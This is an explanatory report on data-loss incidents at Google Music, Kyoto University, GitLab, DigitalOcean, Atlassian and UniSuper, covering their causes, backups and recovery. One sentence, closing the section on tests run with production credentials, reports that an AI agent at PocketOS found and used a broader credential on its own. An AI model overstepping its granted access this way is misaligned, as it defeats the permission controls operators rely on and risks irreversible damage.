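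The songs still had to be reconnected to users' accounts. As the engineers began testing this step, an unrelated failure in Google Music occupied the whole team for two days. They returned to the recovery on 13 March and made all 436,223 songs from the tapes available again. Google counts just under seven days from the complaint to the songs' return, including five for the recovery itself. Without the other failure, the recovery might have taken about three days.

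Google says it returned 1.5 petabytes of audio to users. That works out at about 3.4 gigabytes per song, hundreds of times the size of an ordinary audio file, so the figure cannot be the size of the songs alone. The engineers probably had to read large backup files that also contained other people's music. A single process reading 110 megabytes a second would need about five months to read 1.5 petabytes. Google did it in about two days because it could run thousands of jobs at once.

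Google had also held its annual disaster recovery exercise a few weeks earlier. The tape team already knew the limits of its equipment, and it had tested its tool for matching files to tapes in an exercise. Without that practice, recovery would very likely have taken longer.

### The songs that were not on tape

The tapes held 436,223 of the roughly 600,000 missing songs. The pipeline had deleted the other 161,000 or so before Google backed them up.

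Most of these were songs that customers had bought or received as promotions, and Google quickly restored them from the shop's own copies, which the fault had not affected. Customers had uploaded the rest themselves. From 14 March, Google had the Google Music software on those customers' computers upload the files again, which took more than a week.

This worked only if the customer still had the file. Google describes the recovery as complete but does not say how many uploads failed because the customer no longer had the original. Anyone who had stored their own recordings only on Google Music could have lost them permanently.

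Recovery therefore took much longer than the week needed to restore data from the tapes. More than six weeks passed between the first deletions on 6 February and the end of the uploads, and Google was unaware of the problem for over four of them.

### An update to a running script

The Kyoto deletion began at 17:32 on 14 December 2021 and ended at 12:43 on 16 December, according to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021). The university first feared it had lost nearly 100 terabytes, but later put the loss at about 77 terabytes and 34 million files, belonging to 14 research groups.

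Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the supercomputer, took "100% responsibility" in a letter that the university published and that The Stack, a technology news site, translated in part. The backup program was a script, a list of commands run by the standard Linux program Bash. One command deleted log files more than ten days old. HPE had improved the script and renamed a variable (a label that stands for a value) in that command to make the code easier to read. It then overwrote the old version with the new one while the old version was still running.

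This is dangerous because Bash reads a script from the disk in pieces as it goes. HPE's explanation implies roughly the following sequence:

1. The old script started and stored a value under the variable's old name.
2. HPE replaced the file on the disk with the new version.
3. Bash carried on reading from the same file and so picked up the new text partway through.
4. The new text used the variable's new name, which had no value because the line that set it was in a part of the new script that Bash never ran.

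Bash normally treats a variable with no value as blank. The deletion command therefore ran without the value that should have confined it to the log folder, and it deleted files in the live storage area, `/LARGE0`. The Stack's translation does not include the command, so it is unclear exactly how the blank value caused this. Tom's Hardware's *77TB of Research Data Lost Because of HPE Software Update* includes a second translation, which also describes the log clean-up deleting files under `/LARGE0`.

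The university's dates support HPE's account. The script deleted only files unchanged since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly eleven days before the deletion began. The Linux search command `find` counts a file's age in whole days, so a search for files more than ten days old returns files that are at least eleven days old.

If HPE is right, both versions of the script worked and the fault came only from mixing them, so HPE could have tested the new version from beginning to end without finding a problem. A simple precaution would probably have prevented the loss. HPE could have waited for the script to finish before replacing it, or used the Bash setting that stops a script when it reaches a variable that has not been set.

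The script deleted an average of about 220 files a second for 43 hours. An alarm on the number of deletions would have been much more useful here than at Google Music, because a log-cleanup job should not need to delete millions of files. The age limit may also have delayed discovery, because it spared researchers' newest files and people are less likely to notice that old results are missing.

In 2022 staff at the software company Atlassian gave a deletion script the wrong identifiers. The script deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes, and Atlassian took two weeks to restore them.

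### Why four groups lost their files

Ten of the 14 groups could restore their files from a backup. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research*, which drew on the university's Japanese statement, reported that about 28 terabytes and 25 million files were unrecoverable because no backup existed. That is over a third of the data and nearly three-quarters of the files. It put the loss of research data at about 8 terabytes and did not describe the other 20. Headlines about 77 terabytes of lost research therefore overstate the permanent damage, though the four groups without backups lost work that may have been expensive to produce.

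`/LARGE0` held the live files. The backup program periodically copied them to a second disk system, `/LARGE1`, according to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* (2022). The Stack wrongly called `/LARGE0` backup storage, which would mean that the script had deleted only spare copies.

The university has not said why the four groups had no backup, but they had probably turned it off. Kyoto University's *Use of Storage*, part of the manual for its supercomputers, tells users to enable backup if a second copy matters most to them and to disable it if space matters more. When a group's manager disables backup, the group can use both disk systems for its own files, and the university labels both areas "Unsafe". The manual describes a later version of the system, but the 2022 notice already linked to instructions for changing the backup setting.

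A group might reasonably choose the extra space if the main danger were a broken disk, which large storage systems are built to survive, but that choice is much worse if the system's own maintenance script can delete the files.

The ten groups with backups may also have been lucky. Before the accident, each backup run deleted from `/LARGE1` any file missing from `/LARGE0`, so a run after the deletion would have destroyed the backup too. The university stopped the backup program on 16 December, which probably saved the second copy. The deleted files had not changed for at least eleven days, so any group with a weekly backup should have got back up-to-date versions.

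The university's English notices do not include the date when the ten groups got their files back, so the recovery time is unknown. Backups stayed off until 31 January 2022, which left new work on the supercomputer without an automatic second copy for more than six weeks. The university did not expect the normal weekly schedule to return until mid-February.

### Offline tapes and a second disk

Google recovered almost everything even though it took a month to notice its fault, while Kyoto University permanently lost some data in a deletion that lasted less than two days. In these two cases, having a copy that the program could not delete mattered more than noticing the fault quickly.

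Google's tape backups were independent but incomplete, and Google filled the gap with the shop's copies of tracks and with files on customers' own computers. Nobody had kept these copies as backups, just as nobody had intended Galyn Susman's home computer to be a backup of *Toy Story 2*. There are less likely to be such copies of a research group's simulation results. The group may be able to rerun the calculation if it still has the inputs, but that takes supercomputer time.

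Kyoto's second disk system protected files from the faulty command only until the next backup ran, and it held no copy for four groups. If the Kyoto script had deleted files as slowly as Google's pipeline did, the regular backups would have deleted the second copies long before anyone complained.

Kyoto University has since replaced the faulty part of the script with a method that does not delete anything. If space permits, the backup system now also keeps files for about a week after they disappear from live storage. That would have been long enough in December 2021 for the groups that had a backup, but not for a fault that took 29 days to notice. The change does not help groups that turn backup off, and the university advised users to copy important files to another system themselves.

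## GitLab and DigitalOcean, 2017: two deleted production databases

In 2017 GitLab and the cloud hosting company DigitalOcean each lost their main production database. GitLab's website was down for almost 19 hours, and its users lost about six hours of work. DigitalOcean recovered in just under five hours and lost no data. Both companies spent most of the outage copying an older version of the database back. GitLab had that version only because an engineer had made it that afternoon for a test, whereas DigitalOcean deliberately kept a replica that lagged behind the original.

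### The wrong server

GitLab.com ran on one live database server, db1, with a replica, db2, ready to take over if db1 failed. On the evening of 31 January, spam put db1 under heavy load. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a background job added to the load by trying to hard delete a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and nobody had looked closely enough at the report.

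The replica, db2, fell behind. It kept up to date by reading db1's log of changes, but db1 discarded parts of the log before db2 had read them, and GitLab did not archive the log. Engineers therefore had to rebuild db2 by emptying its data directory, the folder that holds all of a database's files, and copying everything from db1.

GitLab's engineers emptied db2, but the copying program appeared to hang without showing an error. They changed two settings on db1 and restarted it, and the program appeared to hang again. It was working normally, because it waits silently until the live server starts to send data. GitLab's instructions did not mention this, and the engineer who knew about it was not there.

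The engineer doing the repair had said earlier that he was about to stop for the night, according to the notice GitLab (2017) published the next day. At about 23:27 UTC, he guessed that leftover files on db2 were blocking the copy and tried to delete its data directory again, but ran the command on db1. He noticed and stopped it after a second or two, but only about 4.5 of the original 300 gigabytes remained. GitLab's chief executive said in Increment's *The benefits of transparency* that the engineer told his colleagues in the company chat several minutes before the monitoring system raised an alarm.

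An ordinary working replica could have taken over from db1. PostgreSQL does not log files being deleted from the disk, so the replica would not have repeated the deletion. But GitLab's engineers had emptied db2 earlier that evening, which left db1 as the only up-to-date copy during the repair.

GitLab kept notes in a public document during the recovery. According to a saved copy, *Database Incident* (zph, 2017), the chief executive asked about undeleting the files, and someone else suggested that some might survive because a running program still had them open. The engineer answered that PostgreSQL does not keep all its files open and that Azure, the Microsoft cloud service GitLab used, clears deleted data quickly.

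### The backups that failed

GitLab was supposed to have a full database backup stored with Amazon every 24 hours, but engineers found the storage folder empty. The backup ran on an application server that held no database files, so GitLab's software could not detect which version of PostgreSQL was in use and defaulted to 9.2. The live database ran version 9.6, and the mismatch made the backup program stop with an error each time.

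The system sent e-mails about these errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. Pixar's backup errors had also gone unseen, because the log that should have recorded them was on a full disk. No one at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups, so no one found the fault through a test restore.

Azure could also take snapshots of whole disks. GitLab had turned these on for the servers that stored users' code but not for the database servers, because it assumed the other backups were enough. Snapshots might not have helped much anyway, because GitLab had found that restoring one from a different storage account could take hours or days, and one restore had taken more than a week.

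The other copies came from a routine that refreshed the staging database. Every day at 01:00 UTC, it took a snapshot of the production disk and loaded it into staging so that developers could test on recent data. At about 17:20 on 31 January, the engineer ran the routine by hand because he wanted fresh data to test sharing load between several database servers.

GitLab's notice said that of five backup and replication methods, none was "working reliably or set up in the first place". The daily snapshots did work as intended, although GitLab had not designed them for recovery. Without the extra snapshot, which it had by luck, GitLab could have restored the one from 01:00, but it would have lost more than 22 hours of work instead of about six. In *What it was like working for GitLab*, Peterse says that he made the extra snapshot and ran the deletion, and that he is not sure what would have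 happened without the snapshot.

### Why copying took so long

The engineers decided to copy the staging database's files back to production. Staging ran on cheaper, slower Azure disks in another region. The network and processors had spare capacity, but Azure limited the disks to about 60 megabits a second. Moving the data to faster storage first would not have helped, because GitLab would still have had to read it from the same disks.

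Peterse already knew that staging was slow. That afternoon, according to the live notes, he had estimated that the first copy for his replication test would take about 20 hours.

GitLab says the copy took around 18 hours, but its own timeline suggests it may have taken less. The first recovery step in its notes is at 00:36, and the database was back by 17:00, about 16 and a half hours later. At 60 megabits a second, copying 300 gigabytes should take about 11 hours. The engineers were copying a second version of the data at the same time, which may partly explain why it took longer.

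Copying the same 300 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second would take 50 minutes. A little over an hour passed between the deletion and GitLab's first recovery step, and the outage continued for about an hour and a quarter after the database was back. With the faster copy, the outage might have lasted a little over three hours.

### Reconnecting GitLab's data

The second copy was for webhooks, the automatic messages that GitLab sends to other programs when something happens in a project. The staging routine deleted webhooks so that tests could not send real messages. Copying staging back would have removed every user's webhooks, so the engineers set up a separate database from the original snapshot, exported the webhooks and loaded them into production.

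They also raised the database's ID counters by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse the IDs of lost ones, which links or other systems might still refer to.

The site came back at 18:14 UTC on 1 February, 18 hours and 47 minutes after the deletion. Peterse remembers the recovery taking around 24 hours, but GitLab's times are more reliable because they come from its records that day.

GitLab estimated that users had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 new accounts. The postmortem gives both 23:30 and midnight as the end of the data-loss window, but 23:30 is more likely because the deletion happened at 23:27. The load problems had already stopped many users from posting comments that evening, so the same accident on a normal day would probably have destroyed more data.

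The code survived because GitLab stored it on other servers, so some projects had code but no database record. GitLab recreated these projects from their code, but without their issues or merge requests (proposals to add changes to a project). Some merge requests also appeared as open although users had already merged the code.

GitLab then began taking the staging snapshots every hour, made the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using, and planned to make someone responsible for the safety of its data. It chose not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, since that would not protect it from a damaged disk or the many other causes of data loss. It also planned to look into archiving the database log. If it had archived the log before the accident, it could in principle have started from the 17:20 snapshot and replayed almost all the missing work.

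Ten days after the accident, GitLab's regular backups were three days old. GitLab normally made them from a replica to avoid adding load to the live server, but it was still rebuilding its replicas. Its current target is to recover from a full database backup within eight hours.

### DigitalOcean's delayed replica

On 5 April 2017 an automated test deleted DigitalOcean's main database because an engineer had mistakenly configured the test with production credentials. Customers' servers kept running, but customers could not create or manage servers for four hours and 56 minutes.

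DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017) says that staff restored the database from a time-delayed replica. According to *Delayed Replication*, part of the manual for MySQL, another widely used database system, such a replica receives each change immediately but waits before applying it. The waiting changes can therefore survive the loss of the original database. This is probably how DigitalOcean avoided losing any data, although it did not publish the length of the delay or the exact method.

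DigitalOcean also had to restore its other replicas, which suggests that the test had deleted the data with a database command and that the replicas had repeated it.

| Stage | Eastern time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the deletion and starting the recovery | 10:24 to 10:34 | 10 |
| Making a backup of the delayed replica | 10:34 to 11:53 | 79 |
| Copying the backup to the main server | 11:53 to 12:34 | 41 |
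| Loading the backup into the main database | 12:34 to 13:31 | 57 |
| Restoring the other replicas | 13:31 to 15:20 | 109 |

DigitalOcean's staff took ten minutes to start the recovery, compared with over an hour at GitLab, because they knew they had a working copy of the database. Moving data took the remaining 286 minutes, about 97% of the outage.

DigitalOcean blamed its network speed for most of the delay and promised faster connections and hardware. The hardware may have mattered as much as the network. The transfer to the main server took 41 minutes, while making and loading the backup took a total of 136 minutes, at least some of which probably depended on disks and processors. The main database was ready after about three hours, but the service stayed down until staff had also restored the replicas. DigitalOcean did not explain why, but it may have needed the replicas to handle its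 normal traffic.

Some companies avoid the copying by making the delayed replica the new main database. AWS's *Using delayed read replicas for Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL disaster recovery* recommends this and says it allows recovery within minutes. In AWS's demonstration, the replica was ready to take over 70 minutes after the deletion, even though only about 576 megabytes of changes were waiting to be applied. The demonstration was not a speed test and included many checks, but an engineer in a real emergency would need to do most of them.

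DigitalOcean would probably have recovered sooner by making its delayed replica the live database. However, the replica was its only known good copy, and a mistake during the switch could have damaged it. Copying the data first was slower but kept the replica as a fallback.

### From a lucky copy to a planned one

IMVU, a social network with 3D characters, had made the same mistake as GitLab in June 2012, when someone deleted a table from the main database instead of from a standby server under maintenance. The site needed the table to find its users' stored images and products. Cianos explained on the company's engineering blog that IMVU recovered the table from a replica that had fallen behind because of heavy traffic. The company then began deliberately delaying its replicas by two hours.

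Cianos compared the two approaches with an invented example, in which an outage costs a company $10,000 an hour. Rebuilding a table from a backup takes 20 hours and costs $200,000. Switching to a delayed replica takes 50 minutes and costs about $8,300. Savings like these might justify paying for an extra server, but Cianos assumed that staff find the cause in five minutes.

GitLab also added a delayed replica, which it used to recover the deleted label in 2018. A planned copy is better than one that happens to exist because its owner knows where it is and can choose hardware fast enough to restore from it. GitLab had chosen its staging disks to save money, which was reasonable for a test system.

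A longer delay gives staff more time to notice a mistake, but leaves the replica with more changes to apply. GitLab's replica took 50 minutes to apply at most eight hours of changes. At that rate, a replica running a week behind would need at least 17 hours if staff noticed the deletion immediately, about as long as GitLab's slow copy took in 2017. A company could keep one replica a few hours behind for quick recovery and rely on backups for mistakes that take longer to notice.

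### Tests with production credentials

DigitalOcean's accident was an early case of automation with the wrong credentials, but a similar one happened in 2010 at GitHub, which, like GitLab, hosts software projects. A configuration error made GitHub's automated tests run on the production database, and the tests destroyed and recreated the database so that each run started from a clean state. According to GitHub's *Today’s Outage*, a very large table of users' activity slowed the restore, so engineers decided to leave it out and restore it over the following days. Users got the site back sooner but with blank activity pages, and some changes made since the last backup may have been lost for good.

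In June 2016 someone accidentally ran a program for deleting development environments on the UK government's shared platform for hosting applications. According to the platform team's *Incident Report* (2016), the platform was down for 46 minutes and lost every application on it. Users had to upload their applications again from their own source code, but the team took almost three days to tell them they could, so recovery took nearly three days for users. The harm was small because the applications were only tests and demonstrations.

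The GitHub and UK government programs worked as designed, but on the wrong system. DigitalOcean did not say what its test was meant to do. A test that deletes its own database on every run needs permission to delete, so it is safe only if its settings point to the right database. GitHub planned to cut the connection between its test machines and production, which would protect the database even if someone entered the wrong settings again. DigitalOcean planned to restrict what people and programs could do to its main database.

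Both measures protect against a program that uses the credentials an engineer gives it, but an AI agent may also find and use a broader credential on its own, as one did at PocketOS in 2026.

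## Atlassian, 2022: 883 sites deleted in 23 minutes and restored in two weeks

On 5 April 2022 a clean-up script at Atlassian, an Australian company that makes software for organising work, deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Atlassian had sound backups and lost very little data, but it took almost two weeks to restore all the sites. GitLab and DigitalOcean had each lost one database and spent most of their outages copying it back, whereas Atlassian spent most of its outage restoring hundreds of customers to a system that its other customers were still using.

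### Site identifiers in place of app identifiers

A site holds everything that one customer uses. This may include Jira for tracking tasks and faults, Confluence for storing documents, and the customer's user accounts, permissions and add-on apps. Each site and each app installed on it has its own identifier.

One of those apps, Insight, managed records of a company's equipment. Atlassian had built Insight's functions into a Jira product, so the separate app was no longer needed. According to the review that Atlassian (2022) published on 29 April, one team asked another to delete the old app from the sites that still had it, but mistakenly supplied the identifiers of the sites instead of those of the installed apps.

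The deletion interface accepted identifiers for both apps and sites, and deleted whichever it was given. It did not require the engineers to specify which they meant, and it gave no warning. The script worked through the list in order from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC, deleting one site every 1.6 seconds on average.

During the outage, Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, described a second mistake. According to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, the script could either mark sites for deletion, which left them recoverable, or delete them permanently, and the engineers mistakenly ran it in the permanent mode. Atlassian left this out of its later review. If Viswanath was right, the company already had a soft delete, and the sites were lost partly because using it was optional.

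Viswanath also called the script faulty. In the forum thread where Stephen Deasy (2022), Atlassian's head of engineering, was posting updates, a customer named Shane Doerksen objected that the script had run exactly as instructed. Doerksen was right by Viswanath's own account, and the distinction matters because tests are good at finding faults in code but much worse at finding a wrong list.

### Why the checks missed it

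Atlassian followed its normal procedure for changes, and engineers other than the script's author reviewed it. They looked at which part of the interface the script called and how, but nobody checked what the identifiers referred to.

The team also ran the script in staging. This tested whether the code worked, but it could not detect that the list was wrong because the identifiers of real customers' sites do not exist there.

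The engineers then ran the script in production on 30 sites, and it deleted only the Insight app from each. They had collected those identifiers before the misunderstanding between the teams, so the first list contained the correct app identifiers. The success probably made the second run look safer than it was. A trial on 30 entries from the second list would have deleted 30 sites, but Atlassian already knew how to restore small numbers of sites.

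A simple precaution would have been a program that looked up each identifier and printed what it belonged to before deleting anything. The script at Kyoto University also appeared sound, because neither version of the code contained the fault.

Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script deleted the sites through the standard process and each deletion looked legitimate. The first sign of trouble was a customer's support ticket at 07:46, eight minutes after the script started. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then and had nearly 600 to go. Atlassian began its major incident process at 08:17, 16 minutes after the script finished, and connected the ticket to the script at 08:53.

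Staff would have had to act on that first ticket almost immediately to save many sites. An alarm on the total number of deletions, which Google recommended after losing songs, would have been more likely to work, since it is hard to think of a normal reason for 38 sites to close every minute. A limit on how many sites a script could delete would have been better still.

TechTarget's *IT pros lambaste Atlassian communication amid cloud outage* reported an earlier start, 20:12 UTC on 4 April, which it took from Viswanath's account. The later time is more likely because it comes from the fuller investigation, and because the earlier one would mean that hundreds of customers lost their sites and nobody complained for more than 11 hours.

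### 400 customers or 775

For most of the outage, Atlassian said it had affected about 400 customers, but the final count was 775. TechTarget's *Atlassian cloud outage could take weeks to resolve* quoted a company spokesman on 8 April who put the earlier figure at 0.18% of more than 226,000 customers.

Atlassian explained that it had first excluded its own sites, which reduced the 883 to about 700. Many of those were inactive or free, or had few users, so it estimated that around 400 customers had been affected. The figure of 775 customers uses Atlassian's official definition of a customer. Most of the affected users belonged to the original 400.

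This explanation doesn't account for how 700 sites could belong to 775 customers. The estimate of 700 may have been too low, or the official definition may count some sites more than once. The figure of 400 was a reasonable estimate of how many busy organisations had lost their tools, but it understated how many customers had lost a site.

Atlassian reported its progress in percentages of users and did not publish the total. In an article quoted in Slashdot's *Inside the Longest Atlassian Outage of All Time*, Gergely Orosz, who writes a software engineering newsletter, estimated that 50,000 to 400,000 people had lost access. One affected customer told TechTarget that it used Jira for all its communication with customers and partners and had gone back to Outlook and colour-coded mailboxes.

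### Good backups of shared stores

Atlassian kept backups for 30 days and could restore any one of its data stores to a chosen moment in that period. Nothing could change the backups once they were written, so the script could not affect them. Atlassian also kept replicas in separate data centres, which could take over from a failed one within about two minutes, but these did not protect against deletion.

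The way the stores were arranged made recovery difficult. Each store held many customers' data, which is cheaper than giving every customer a separate database. Each customer's data was also spread across many stores, with user accounts in one, documents in another and attachments in a third. If engineers had restored a whole store to its state on the morning of 5 April, they would have erased everything the other customers in it had done since.

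Suppose, for illustration, that a store holds 100 customers and the script has deleted three. The engineers have to:

1. find the three customers' records in the backup and extract them;
2. insert them into the live store while the other 97 customers carry on working;
3. do the same in every other store that held part of those three sites;
4. check that the parts still fit together.

In 2018, GitLab recovered one deleted label and merged it into production in 90 minutes, a small version of what Atlassian had to do for 883 sites, each with several products.

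Atlassian could restore all its customers into a new, empty environment, and it regularly recovered individual customers who had deleted their own data. But it had not automated restoring a large group of customers into an environment already in use, so on the first day engineers had a working procedure for a single site and no quick way to repeat it hundreds of times.

### New sites with new identifiers

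Engineers started with their existing restoration procedure. One group carried it out by hand on a few sites while another wrote software to run it on larger batches. For each deleted site, engineers created a new one with the right licences and products, moved it to the right region, and then restored its settings, user accounts, databases, attachments and apps. The procedure had about 70 steps, and most could not start until the previous one was finished.

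Many of those steps were needed only because a new site came with new identifiers. Atlassian's systems treated a site's identifier as permanent, so they copied it into their own records to refer to the site. After a restore, those records were intact but still contained the deleted site's identifier, so engineers had to find it in each system and replace it with the new one.

The same was true of apps made by other companies, which Atlassian could correct only by working with each app's vendor for every site. Atlassian told vendors that it would restore customers' apps along with their sites, and kept each vendor informed through support tickets. One vendor wrote that a dozen of its customers were affected.

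Once engineers had improved this method, restoring a batch of up to 60 sites took about 48 hours. The 883 sites made about 15 batches, which would have taken a month to restore one after another. Atlassian ran some batches in parallel and still expected to need three weeks. Individual customers waited longer than 48 hours. On 12 April, Viswanath said that restoring each one took four to five days from beginning to end, which probably included checks by staff and customers.

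Atlassian restored 112 sites with this method between 5 and 14 April. They were home to 53% of the affected users.

### Bringing back the old identifiers

On 9 April the engineers proposed a second method, recreating each deleted site's records under their original identifiers. They began with each site's entry in the central catalogue. Once the old identifier was valid again, records in other systems that referred to it were correct without editing, and Atlassian no longer had to involve every app vendor.

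The second method had just over 30 steps, less than half as many as the first. Fewer of them depended on each other, so engineers could run many at the same time. They also started the slowest jobs, such as restoring large databases, first. It took about 12 hours to restore a site this way, and Atlassian used the method for the remaining 771 sites between 14 and 17 April.

GitLab had done the opposite in 2017, when it raised its counters so that new records would not reuse the numbers of lost ones. Both companies wanted to ensure that a link containing an old identifier would never lead to a different item. GitLab could not recover its missing records, so it stopped using their numbers, whereas Atlassian had the original data and could safely use the old identifiers again.

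To introduce the new method, engineers had to rewrite much of the software they had built that week, test the result from scratch and keep the first method running in the meantime. They first used the new method at large scale five days after it was proposed. The change still saved roughly 8 to 12 days. Atlassian had estimated that the first method would take three weeks, so it would have finished between 26 and 30 April, depending on whether the three weeks ran from the deletion or from the day of the proposal.

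However, the figures of 112 and 771 sites exaggerate the difference between the methods, because sites in the first group averaged about eight times as many users, and larger sites generally take longer to restore. The 48 hours is also the time for a batch of sites, while the 12 hours is for a single site. The clearest evidence that identifiers caused much of the delay is how many steps engineers could skip once they stopped changing the identifiers.

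Atlassian's public log, Atlassian's *Multiple sites showing down/under maintenance* (2022), shows how the pace changed.

| Time of update (UTC) | Affected users with a working site |
|---|---|
| 11 April, 08:27 | Over 35% |
| 13 April, 03:37 | 45% |
| 14 April, 20:01 | 53% |
| 15 April, 20:06 | 62% |
| 16 April, 01:42 | 78% |
| 17 April, 04:19 | 99% |
| 17 April, 21:48 | All |

Restoring the first 53% took nine and a half days, and the rest took three more. The last update in the table came 12 days and 14 hours after the deletion began. Atlassian closed the incident late on 18 April, so it describes the outage as lasting up to 14 days.

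### Checking every site

After restoring a site, Atlassian's staff checked that it worked, then asked the customer to check it, and only then let the customer's other users in. When engineers began restoring data faster, these checks became the limit on how fast sites could return.

Atlassian put more than 450 support engineers on the work, in shifts around the clock, with written procedures for what to test. It also automated some of the checks, and on 14 April it said this had halved the time its own staff needed. From 8 April it stopped all other changes to its software so that they could not damage the restored data or distract the people working on it.

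This was slow, but it avoided Pixar's mistake with *Toy Story 2*, when the crew resumed work on a restored copy that nobody could compare with the original. Atlassian's customers knew what their own sites should contain. But the last stage of the recovery depended on someone at the customer being available, and on Atlassian knowing whom to ask.

### Five minutes of lost work

Engineers restored all the main data stores to the same moment, five minutes before the deletion, so that they would be consistent with each other. They brought the secondary stores to the same point or replayed recorded events to catch them up. The data-loss window was therefore five minutes for most customers, compared with about six hours at GitLab.

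Atlassian was less consistent with 57 customers whose sites it restored early in the outage. Staff fetched some backups by hand without a common rule, and restored some Confluence and Insight databases to an older point. An audit after the restoration found the problem. Atlassian recovered the missing data, but these customers were already using their sites again, so it had to help them merge the older work with the new. The merging was still going on when Atlassian published its review, so its statement that no customer lost more than five minutes of data is true only if that work succeeded.

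Atlassian said it had met its one-hour target for the data-loss window (the recovery point objective) but missed its target for recovery time (the recovery time objective).

Atlassian did not give its recovery time target in the review. Four months later, a reply to a forum question (Kian, 2017) quoted Atlassian documentation that put the target at under six hours. Atlassian still publishes targets of six hours and one hour. If the six-hour target already applied in April 2022, the last customers waited about 50 times as long.

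Frequent backups were enough to meet the first target, but meeting the second required a practised way to restore the data. Atlassian had practised recovering from the failure of a data centre, a single service or a single site. Its six-hour target may have been realistic for those accidents, but nobody had tested it for the deletion of hundreds of sites.

### Customers who could not reach support

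The script also deleted each site's web address and its administrators' contact details from production. Atlassian's support form required customers to log in and enter a valid site address, so most affected customers could not use it to report the loss. The company later advised them to choose the form's billing option.

Atlassian also had trouble contacting affected customers. It wrote to the billing and technical contacts it had on file, but many were out of date. Staff rebuilt the list from billing systems, earlier support tickets and other backups. The support software used the deleted customer details to sort tickets by urgency, so tickets about the outage did not appear in the right queues. Staff took several days to build a replacement because they had to do it inside the live support system.

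The company was also slow to say what it did know. It identified the cause within 75 minutes of the start of the deletion, but its first broad public message on Twitter came on 7 April, its e-mail apology on 8 April and Viswanath's detailed explanation on 12 April. The status log gave no progress figure until 11 April, and many of the updates before then repeated earlier ones word for word.

Doerksen called Atlassian's messages "a thousand words about nothing". The chief information officer of another affected company wrote that he had received no information and could not get a sales contact to return his calls. In reply to Doerksen, Atlassian admitted that it should have been more open earlier, and said that its annual conference and Covid infections in its communications team had made matters worse. An early warning that the outage could last for weeks would have let customers set up a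 temporary replacement, though it would not have restored any site sooner.

The deletions also caused problems for vendors of third-party apps. Atlassian waived customers' charges for these apps and paid the vendors itself, but its sales system did not record transactions with a price of zero. In the developer forum discussion where Atlassian announced the arrangement, one vendor wrote that its reports were counting the affected customers as cancellations and that it had already spent several days trying to correct the figures. Atlassian also asked vendors to extend the expiry dates of the affected apps, because otherwise the customers' data might be deleted again, this time by the vendors.

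### What Atlassian changed

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites. It then promised to use soft deletes everywhere. Engineers would have to test a way to reverse any new deletion, try the deletion on Atlassian's own sites and then extend it to customers in stages. The company also planned to automate the recovery of large groups of sites and rehearse it regularly.

In August 2022 Atlassian reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete sites and products, leaving only those that needed to, such as customer support. It had designed delayed deletions and started to build them, and it had a way to retrieve customers' contact details if the live copy disappeared. It scheduled its first recovery exercise, on the scale of the April accident, for the last quarter of the year.

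By November the hands-on recovery exercise appeared to have been delayed. Atlassian had held a tabletop exercise, in which teams talk through an accident without restoring anything, and planned the hands-on version for the following quarter, using invented sites. It had finished a contact form that did not require a login. It had not yet introduced delayed deletion, which would suspend a site for 14 days before removing it. Meanwhile, the site's administrators would see a warning and could ask for the site back.

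That change would very probably have prevented most of the harm in April, because Atlassian knew the cause within hours and would have had two weeks to reverse the deletion. The second restoration method had already shown that undoing the deletion and keeping the site's original identity was the quickest way to recover.

Customers can now restore a deleted individual product and its data within 14 days unless they chose immediate deletion, according to Atlassian's *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*. After that, they may need their own copy. In 2022 Atlassian said that it regularly used its backups to recover data for customers who had deleted it themselves. It now says that it does not, and advises customers to make regular backups.

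## UniSuper, 2024: a pension fund's private cloud deleted by Google

On 1 May 2024 Google's software deleted the system behind the online services of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that managed more than A$135 billion for over 647,000 members. Members were locked out for more than eight days, and UniSuper needed two weeks to bring back all its online services. Google staff had left one field blank while setting up the system about a year earlier, and the software had filled in an expiry date. Nobody issued a delete command, unlike at Atlassian, where engineers had run a deletion script on the wrong list.

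### A blank field and a one-year term

UniSuper had split its systems between Microsoft's Azure and its own two data centres, and moved many of them to Google in the year before the outage, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024). It used a Google service whose customers rent one or more private clouds to run virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical ones. As Compton (2024) explains in *What went wrong with UniSuper and Google Cloud?*, each private cloud contains the physical servers, their storage, their network and the server that manages them. Deleting a private cloud therefore removes the machines as well as the data on them.

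According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), published on 24 May, the deletion happened in four steps:

1. In early 2023 UniSuper needed a private cloud with particular requirements for where its capacity was placed, so Google's staff set it up with an internal tool.
2. They left one field in the tool blank.
3. The system filled the blank with a default value, a fixed term of one year. Google did not know at the time that this would happen.
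4. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud.

A one-year term that ended on 1 May 2024 must have begun around the start of May 2023, which is late to call "early 2023". Google did not publish the exact day.

Google said its staff had followed its control procedures, so those procedures evidently allowed someone to leave the field empty. The Kyoto University deletion also began with a blank value, but that blank changed what a deletion command removed, and the damage started at once. UniSuper's system worked normally for a year, so nobody had a reason to check how Google had set it up.

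Google had stopped using the tool in the last quarter of 2023, when it automated that kind of setup, but UniSuper's end date was already in Google's records. After the outage, Google searched its database and checked every customer's private cloud by hand for the same problem. It also corrected the behaviour that had scheduled the deletion.

UniSuper received no warning because Google notifies customers only before deletions they have requested, and the expiry of a default term did not count as a request. The notice would have been most useful here, since a customer who requests a deletion already knows about it.

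Google Cloud wrote that its services combine soft deletes, advance notice and human checks "as appropriate", but did not say whether UniSuper's private cloud had a waiting period. The 30-day hold on deleted projects did not apply, because Google had deleted only a private cloud, not the project containing it. When a customer asked to delete a private cloud, the deletion was delayed by three hours by default, according to a July 2024 version of Google Cloud's programmers' reference. The customer could cancel during that time, or set the delay to zero. A three-hour delay overnight would have given UniSuper very little time to find the cause.

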